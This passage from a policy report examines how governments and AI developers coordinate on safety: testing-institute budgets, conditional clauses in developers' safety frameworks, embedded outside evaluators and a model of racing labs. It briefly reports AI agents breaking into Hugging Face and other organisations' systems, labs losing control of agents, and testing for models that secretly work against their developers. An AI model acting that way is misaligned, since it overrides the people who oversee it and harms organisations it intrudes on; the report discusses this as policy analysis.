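| Britain | October 2026 | A further £120 million announced |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50 million over five years, promised in the federal budget |

The American figures come partly from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI needed more money to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. The House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million.

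IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 even if the center bought nothing else. IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million to run only basic tests, and $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do everything in the administration's AI plan.

These comparisons make the American effort look smaller than it is. Congress gave NIST a total of $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the center's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Other American agencies also test models, and AI companies pay for many tests themselves. The budgets also cover different work. The EU's AI Office, for example, enforces the bloc's AI law as well as assessing models.

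Britain announced the first £100 million of its large budget in 2023, when the Biden administration was promoting international cooperation on AI and about to set up its own institute, so the spending can't have begun as a response to doubt about Trump. If anything, Britain's lead suggests that some governments will pay for tests because they want the expertise, regardless of how much the US spends.

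### The network of institutes

The United States announced an international network of safety institutes in 2024. It too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluating models. Members also showed each other their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This added to the allies' shared safety work, and most of it doesn't depend on the American government, since a Japanese tester, for example, can use a better method whether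 or not CAISI does.

The United States remains a member, though Chatham House describes it as part of the network "on paper". Chatham House also notes that the network exists to share information, not to take political action. That may have helped the network survive the change of administration, since Washington has little to object to in a technical meeting about measurement. But it also means the network can't oblige anyone to act on a test result.

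### Where allies did less

The clearest retreat from AI safety was by the G7, a group of large democracies. In 2023 it drew up a code of conduct in which it asked AI developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. Its leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety" and dealt mainly with economic growth, energy and the adoption of AI.

Kraus found similar changes elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI harms, the Swedish prime minister asked for a pause in introducing the EU's AI Act, and Britain kept postponing its own AI legislation. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not study bias or freedom of speech. Kraus accepts that the new name could be seen as mostly branding. The institute still tests models for the most severe dangers, so this change probably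 did little harm to other countries.

The EU's biggest step back was to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, which cover systems used in areas such as hiring or lending and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package became law in July 2026 and moved the main dates from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

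This reduced safety, but only part of the loss was to shared safety. Rules on hiring software mainly protect people in Europe. The AI Act deals separately with the most powerful general-purpose models, whose failures could harm people anywhere. Leicht, who is sceptical of the Act as a whole, thinks the safety chapter of the code of practice for those models is a very effective way to implement the law. But he doubts that the EU would enforce it against an American developer that found it burdensome, because the developer could ask Washington for help.

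### Where allies did more

In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. The British institute had just tested an earlier Mythos model and shown it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Britain promised to publish its advice on evaluations at the July meeting of the institutes, and the network's guidance appeared on schedule.

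Sharing methods with more countries increases the amount of shared safety work. It is also partly a hedge, because it gives Britain other partners if American cooperation fails. Kendall was careful to say that this sharing did not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. CSIS recommended that Europeans show the same tact on defence.

Britain had also begun turning to other countries earlier. By August 2025 its institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with Canada's, and the British government had held its first AI dialogue with China. Because these steps came before the June and September interruptions, the interruptions can't explain them, but Trump's election and the Paris summit might.

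In September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president made a bolder proposal. They called for mandatory independent safety tests before developers release a frontier model, and for international reporting of incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability. More than 20 leaders, including Ireland's, supported the call. Singapore's foreign minister separately suggested a UN convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change.

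These governments asked for more shared safety measures while the White House was loudly rejecting them, which is some evidence against the idea that an unwilling leader discourages its allies. But supporting a call requires little of a government, and because most of the world's frontier developers are American or Chinese, companies in those two countries would bear most of the cost of compulsory tests. China did not sign, although its ambassador told the Security Council that he wanted a global framework for governing AI.

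The proposal would also be hard to carry out without Washington. The signatories could refuse to let untested models into their markets, but they couldn't stop an American company from building one or using it in the United States. If they later had to spend money or give up access to American products, their confidence in one another and in the United States would matter much more than when they signed.

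### Preparing to manage without the Americans

Some governments have begun to prepare in case they lose access to American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that Europeans fear the United States might use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems and force them into a diplomatic agreement. The EU has responded with plans for "AI factories" and a package of measures to strengthen its own AI and cloud computing. Worldwide, governments may spend tens of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure over five years.

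Most of this spending has nothing to do with safety, and much of it would have happened anyway, because governments also hope that AI will make their economies grow. Fear of dependence had not yet changed much of what governments bought by early 2026, when the Atlantic Council still considered a large shift of public contracts from American to local companies "more a risk than a reality".

The June order made the fear more reasonable. Nine days earlier, Chatham House had described middle powers as choosing between aligning with an American or Chinese company and coordinating with each other. A country that aligned would offer the company data, energy or special treatment in return for its best models, while countries that coordinated would share information and respond to crises together. Chatham House warned that alignment did not guarantee access during a crisis. After the order, even Anthropic's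 foreign employees lost access to its newest model for two weeks.

The United States would prefer its allies to align with it. Its AI export programme offers to connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology, with financing from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank. The US also runs Pax Silica, which The Irish Times describes as an effort to reduce Western reliance on Chinese suppliers of chips and AI. An ally that joins Pax Silica hedges against China and ties itself more closely to the US. Joining does not in itself change what the ally does for shared AI safety, though it may make American wishes harder to refuse. China's UN ambassador accused the US government of creating "exclusive small circles" and forcing countries to pick sides.

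The most ambitious way for allies to hedge would be to build their own frontier model. Leicht criticises AI safety advocates for hesitating to support European frontier models and computing centres. They worry about adding another competitor to the race. He thinks this is a bad reason to hesitate, though he allows that such projects might be economically unwise. In his view, middle powers could influence how others develop AI only once they are strong enough to act as a third centre of power.

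Such a model would have mixed effects on shared safety. Allied researchers could study it without an American company's permission, and a White House request could not interrupt their work. A project near the frontier might also give its members something to offer in negotiations over restraint. But thieves would have another set of weights to steal, and a government that had spent billions on catching up might be less willing to slow down. The project might also take money and engineers from the testing institutes.

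Leicht thinks most middle powers should concentrate on protecting themselves. The American government can regulate AI models if it worries about their misuse, but he argues that the EU can't do so effectively and should pay for defences against attacks instead. These defences may also benefit other countries, for example if a European laboratory develops a better way to detect a dangerous virus.

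### Was doubt the reason?

France began to turn away from strict AI rules well before Trump's return, and hopes for growth and the wish to protect a national company explain the change better than doubt about Washington does. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, ChatGPT had become famous and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Joe Biden was then president, and his administration was encouraging AI companies to make safety commitments.

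Doubt about American commitment to AI safety also gave the EU no obvious reason to delay its rules for high-risk AI. A European who is turned down for a job by faulty software suffers the same harm whether or not the White House keeps its promises. The Commission did have an economic reason for the delay, since European businesses had complained about the cost of complying.

American pressure is another possible cause. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital rules harmed American companies, and his administration later lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted calmer relations with Washington may have hesitated to push AI policies that Trump disliked. This could also reflect doubt about American commitment, but to something other than AI safety. For example, a government that fears losing American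 help for Ukraine may give way on AI without considering whether the US would act on the results of a safety test.

Tariff pressure is different from doubt about American commitment to AI safety, though the two are easy to confuse because both could lead an ally to do less after a change of president. An American promise to act on foreign test results should reassure a doubtful ally, but it would not help a government that had weakened its laws to avoid tariffs.

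Some governments may simply have thought the danger was small. Safety faded from official statements in 2025 and returned in 2026, which fits this explanation. Kendall announced her plans for cooperation after the tests of Mythos. The Norwegian-Finnish call followed a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations. Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had similar incidents.

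This timing is the best evidence that doubt was not the main influence on the allies. They had more reason to distrust Washington in 2026 than in 2025, because it had by then interrupted their access to models, stopped publishing its test results and rejected global governance at the UN. If doubt had controlled their effort, they should have done less, but Britain increased its institute's funding, the network produced joint guidance, and more than 20 leaders asked for compulsory testing. A rising sense of danger fits both years better, though it is hard to be confident with so few governments and only two years to compare.

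Lack of leverage best explains allies' under-investment when combined with doubt about American commitment. Leicht argues that no American government, Democratic or Republican, will let foreigners decide how it treats its AI companies. But an ally without leverage could still find testing worthwhile if it expected the Americans to act on the results of their own accord. Lack of leverage matters most when the ally doubts that they will, because it cannot change their minds. A minister who says "we have no influence" may therefore mean both that the country lacks leverage and that it doubts the Americans will act.

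Doubt has probably affected which work allies choose more than how much they do. Fear of a kill switch would explain why Europeans want their own computing centres, and uncertain access to American models gives Britain a good reason to look for other partners. If the doubts grow, money will probably move from work that needs American cooperation, such as testing models before release, to work that is useful without it. Britain's spending plans for late 2026 showed no clear sign of this shift. They included £120 million for the institute that depends on American models and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory that would be useful even if American companies ignored British warnings.

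## Do AI developers tie their safety measures to what their rivals do?

Several of the largest AI developers make some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals do. They state these conditions in the frameworks they publish to explain which tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Governments, by contrast, rarely admit that doubt about Washington's commitment makes them do less on AI safety, so outsiders have to infer it from budgets and speeches.

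### Which developer is the leader?

OpenAI had a good claim to lead on capability in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. But Anthropic's Mythos models had alarmed governments a few months earlier, and a single release can change which developer leads again.

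A developer with a large market share matters for a different reason. If it keeps selling a risky kind of model while a smaller rival holds back, the rival's customers can switch to it. The larger company therefore has a big influence on how much business other developers lose by holding back, even when its models are not the best.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to lead by example. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was much smaller than Google. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Other developers may therefore learn what is possible from one company and what is expected of them from another.

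### What the conditional clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Under the framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

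The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to the risk from everyone else's. This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of success with a rival's poorly guarded model. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above the rival's, the terrorist gains little, because the rival's model is already available and easier to misuse.

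Accident risk works differently because each developer's risk adds to the total. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI agents in a given year, OpenAI has a 1% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11%. If OpenAI relaxes its controls until its own chance is 9%, it is still more careful than the rival, but the chance of at least one accident rises to about 18%. OpenAI's own condition about overall risk should therefore rule out relaxing controls in this way. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this type, and it would have been no less harmful if other companies had been careless too.

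Staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition by itself. If three developers' safeguards score 5, 4 and 2 on some scale, the first two could both drop to just above 2 and still be more protective than the third.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This goes further than OpenAI's clause, which requires a rival to have done something dangerous, because Google DeepMind's wording could apply when others had simply not acted.

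Meta's framework from the same month treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's might no longer count as critical, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception. This makes the condition harder for outsiders to notice than OpenAI's, which requires the company to announce that it is lowering its safeguards.

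### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Until 2026 Anthropic's promise to pause hardly depended on its rivals. Its original 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But both versions made exceptions for reckless rivals. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, and in a footnote to the 2025 version Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer went ahead without comparable ones.

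Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against people who want help with biological weapons. The second contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the recommendations in the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

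Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor finds a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it when it can do so at a similar cost, but it does not have to delay its model.

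Anthropic has therefore made no firm promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This situation is probably the most dangerous and may also be the most likely. In the earlier example, three parties who were each 80% reliable all held back only about half the time. Strong evidence that three competitors had all contained the risk would be even rarer. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified that statement in April.

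Both promises also apply only to models the policy calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to continue. In July Anthropic specified that a constant overall pace does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it met either test.

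### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The company gave three main reasons for the change. One was that its tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Such ambiguous results were not going to persuade other companies or governments to act.

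Another reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but found that they cared more about competitiveness and growth. It also thought that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

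In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the earlier example, Anthropic expects to lose out by holding back and get nothing in return, and it thinks the world might be worse off as well.

Here the doubt is about the commitment of the least careful competitor rather than the leader. A dozen trustworthy companies would not reassure Anthropic if one more with comparable models seemed ready to cut corners on safety. This doubt is harder to remove than an ally's doubt about Washington, because somebody has to vouch for every company near the frontier, including any that joins later.

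Doubt about rivals explains only part of the change. A company facing thieves backed by a foreign state would still need government help even if every competitor kept its word. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected trouble, and it acknowledges that no rival has yet put it in the position it fears.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far. Some critics replied to Anthropic that an unconditional promise was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. They argued that if the company had only ever meant to pause when others did, it could have written that in 2023.

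The critics are right that the two promises are very different, but the old one was weaker than it looked. It already made exceptions for cases where rivals acted recklessly, and Anthropic's board could always rewrite the policy, as it eventually did. A rival that had relied on the pledge in 2023 would have learned that a developer keeps its promise only until the promise becomes too burdensome, and so would have good reason to rely less on the next one.

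### Did other developers follow?

There is no clear case of another developer weakening its framework because Anthropic weakened its own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their conditional clauses about a year earlier. Anthropic's own exceptions for reckless rivals were older still, so it is hard to say which company influenced which.

OpenAI's largest changes later in 2026 went in the opposite direction. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the early results for Astra as reasons. The 2025 framework also required OpenAI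 to halt development of a model at the highest danger level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to stop first. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the additional computing at roughly 20%. That is a lot for a company short of chips, and a rival that does not monitor its training avoids it.

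The new framework took longer. OpenAI still used the old one to rate Astra in September, and OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training without an internet connection and a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

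These events are poor evidence that developers copy each other's retreats on safety. OpenAI had just caused an embarrassing accident, so it had strong reasons of its own to be careful. A developer without such an accident might have responded differently to Anthropic's change.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

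Outside testers had usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. It hoped to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the incident did involve an unreleased model.

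Anthropic began carrying out its promise within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

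OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI show how much weaker the second promise was than the first.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
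| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Open with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with anyone else who gets in touch |
| Publishing | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before Apollo can publish what it learned |

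The details of METR's arrangement come partly from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objects that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks this matters because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

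*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of a later promise to the White House and did not mention the promise of 12 September. METR's terms are somewhat better than a list of restrictions suggests, because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.

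In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less if the staff are afraid to speak.

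The sequence looks like the laboratory games, in which followers usually gave somewhat less than the leader. However, OpenAI was also under pressure unrelated to Anthropic's example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators, and claimed that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI might have invited evaluators in by November even if Amodei had never written his essay.

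Anthropic gave up a nearly unconditional promise to pause in February but made an unconditional promise about evaluators in September. The two measures carry very different risks. A company that pauses alone can lose its customers to a competitor, while one that admits six evaluators risks some embarrassment and perhaps a leaked secret. The company that admits evaluators also learns about its own faults and can tell customers that somebody else has checked its work, whether or not OpenAI does the same.

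### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their pledges included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not illegal. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and showed no wish to regulate the companies himself.

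The Accord brought in companies that had not joined the exchange between Amodei and Altman, including Meta, but it set a lower standard than the two men had. It left open how much access evaluators would get, who would pay them and who they would report to, so a company could hire an outside auditor without giving the auditor anything like an employee's access. OpenAI could therefore plausibly claim in November that it was keeping its word to the White House while delivering less than Altman had offered on his own.

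This may be a general problem with joint promises. Six companies can usually agree only on what the least willing of them will accept, and a more ambitious company can then cite the agreement to justify doing less than it had planned. A weak standard could still help if it gets a reluctant company to let in an outside evaluator for the first time. Whether the Accord has done this at Google, Meta or xAI matters more than whether OpenAI and Anthropic comply, because those two had already promised more.

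### Who pays for shared safety work?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the closest thing AI developers have to an alliance with a common budget. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. With several philanthropic donors, it announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and about dangerous capabilities.

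The Forum's initial fund of $10 million is very little for companies of this size. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or twenty times that fund. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies decide what counts as investment in safety, and some of Accenture's money will presumably help it sell services. Even so, the developers prefer to spend on safety work they control.

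The joint-product model of defence spending predicts this. A company's own safety team improves its own products and may also produce research that everyone can use. A company gets hardly any private benefit from contributing to a common fund, so each member has a reason to give little even if it trusts the others completely. The Forum's modest fund is therefore better evidence of free-riding than of doubt.

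Developers have also shared work without pooling money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, as OpenAI described that August. An exchange like this needs little trust, because each company can see within weeks whether the other has done its part and loses only some staff time if the other has not.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. Donors would then pay part of the cost of checking some of the world's richest companies. There is a good reason for this, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture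 has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

Developers could avoid this conflict by paying into a common fund that chose the evaluators. Everyone would then have to trust the fund and one another, and the developers would give up the power to decide who examines them.

### Protection or excuse?

A developer may make its safety measures conditional on what its rivals do because it fears they will exploit its restraint, or because it wants to spend less on safety and blame somebody else. It would write much the same clause in either case, so readers can't tell its motive from the wording alone.

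Whether a clause provides for raising or lowering safeguards gives some indication of the company's motive. A company that mainly fears exploitation should be willing to do more when its rivals become more careful. Anthropic's policy commits it to this, at least for highly capable models, while OpenAI's clause provides only for lowering safeguards. By the earlier test for separating doubters from free-riders, Anthropic has described itself as a doubter, because reassurance would raise its contribution. It has not yet had to prove this by making a large sacrifice.

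Under the protective reading, a company would attach conditions to measures that rivals can exploit, such as a long pause, but not to every burdensome measure. Anthropic's choices fit this fairly well. OpenAI's monitoring and short pause do too, since both were burdensome and neither depended on rivals. But the pause is limited evidence, because it lasted only two weeks and OpenAI had little choice about being seen to stop after letting its agents break into another firm.

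The strongest support for the excuse reading is that the developer itself decides whether the exception applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement. A company eager to release a model will find it easy to think badly of its competitors, especially if they keep their safety work secret, as they often have commercial reasons to do.

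Anthropic has set itself some conditions for relying on comparisons with rivals. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is involved in the company's governance, must both approve the risk report. The report must explain how the competitors compare and what Anthropic did to push for regulation. METR may be able to check Anthropic's half of the comparison. It also works inside OpenAI, but presumably cannot tell one client what it has seen at the other.

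The timing of the February change slightly supports reading it as an excuse. Anthropic could have kept its old promise until a careless rival put it under real pressure, and used the existing exception then. But waiting would have meant lowering its safeguards in the middle of a crisis, with a finished model and impatient investors. Stating a promise's limits in advance is also more honest than stretching an exception later, although it removes any chance that the company would have kept the original promise.

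On balance, Anthropic's clause looks more like protection than an excuse. OpenAI's is harder to judge because the company gives so little detail about what would make it do more. Even sincere clauses can do harm. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. If each developer waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful, all of them can keep waiting, and each can cite the others' reluctance to commit as proof that it was right to doubt them.

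## How much can one developer's restraint achieve?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a developer that stopped alone would leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Mathematical models of AI races can help check this argument. In an early model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, several teams race to build a powerful AI first. Each team decides how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The winner gets the prize, but if its carelessness leads to a disaster, everybody suffers.

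### A race between three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares how fast three labs would go if each chose its own pace with how fast they would go if one rule bound them all. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, each lab uses half its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles its speed. A lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power therefore finishes after 22 months instead of 18.

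The danger is that a lab loses control of its AI. Some of this hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and it grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with every gain in capability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts of the hazard. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more when it reaches each stage but also spends longer there. With Gan's figures, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would increase the risk.

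A lab gains by arriving early because customers may stay with whoever gets there first. Suppose, using Gan's proportions, that each lab's business will be worth 100 if there is no catastrophe and that the commercial prize is worth another 300. Three labs that arrive together each have a one-third chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses and the prize.

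Suppose one of three labs could lower the total hazard by 0.02 by waiting another month. Each lab would gain about 2% from this, or 6% altogether, but the lab deciding whether to wait counts only its own 2%. It would also lose about 2.5% because its rivals would become more likely to win the prize, and 0.25% because its income would arrive later, so it doesn't wait. If all three waited together, each would gain 6% and lose only 0.25%, since nobody's chance of winning the prize would change.

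Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 5.8%. Each lab would spend 0.06% of its computing power on making models more capable. Because each lab's computing power keeps doubling, by the end that share would be more than the whole lab had at the start. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

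The contest for the prize and the labs' disregard for one another's losses reinforce each other. Without the contest, the risk would fall to 12%. If the contest continued but each lab took into account all the hazard created by its own research, the risk would be 33%.

### When only one lab slows down

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab commits itself to a slower pace and the other two are free to respond.

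| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one lab adopts the coordinated pace on its own, it achieves 27% of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that a common rule would bring. This figure slightly understates the lab's contribution, because the probability falls slowly while the total hazard is still high. The lab achieves about 40% of the reduction in hazard, more than its one-third share of the industry.

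The rivals slow only part of the way because most of their reasons for speed haven't changed. Another month's wait by either one still removes the same amount of hazard, so another lab's caution does not make its own more valuable. Only the contest changes. With one lab out of the contest, a head start shifts the odds between the other two a little more, which gives them a reason to hurry. But each now has almost a 50% chance of winning, so any increase is smaller in proportion to the chance it already has. On balance, Gan's formula implies that arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.5% to each rival instead of 2.75%. This small change is enough to lower each rival's research share from 50% to 35%.

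In a race between three labs, the rivals respond to one lab's slight restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's own business. If it is worth less, they could speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so slight restraint has no effect on the rivals. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times a lab's own business for them to slow down.

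Restraint also lowers the expected payoff of the lab that shows it. With a business worth 100 and a prize worth 300, each racing lab can expect about 48, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. A lab that slows to the coordinated pace alone can expect only about 38, because its chance of winning the prize falls to around 1%, while each of its rivals can expect just over 100. Under a common rule, each of the three labs could expect about 159.

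This calculation assumes the rivals are certain that the restrained lab will keep to its pace. If they didn't believe it and stayed at 50%, but the lab slowed down anyway, the risk would be about 61%. The lab's own restraint therefore lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, and its rivals' complete trust lowers it by only 4 more, to 57%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two rivals, which race even though they trust the restrained lab.

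Trust in everyone would have a much larger effect. By a rough calculation from the same formulas, a lab that could count on both rivals to stay at 0.06% would choose a research share of about 4%, which would give it a better than 85% chance of the prize. That share is far below 50%, but more than fifty times its rivals' share. The rivals would then have good reason to speed up too, so a voluntary agreement would not last.

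### Safety audits without a speed limit

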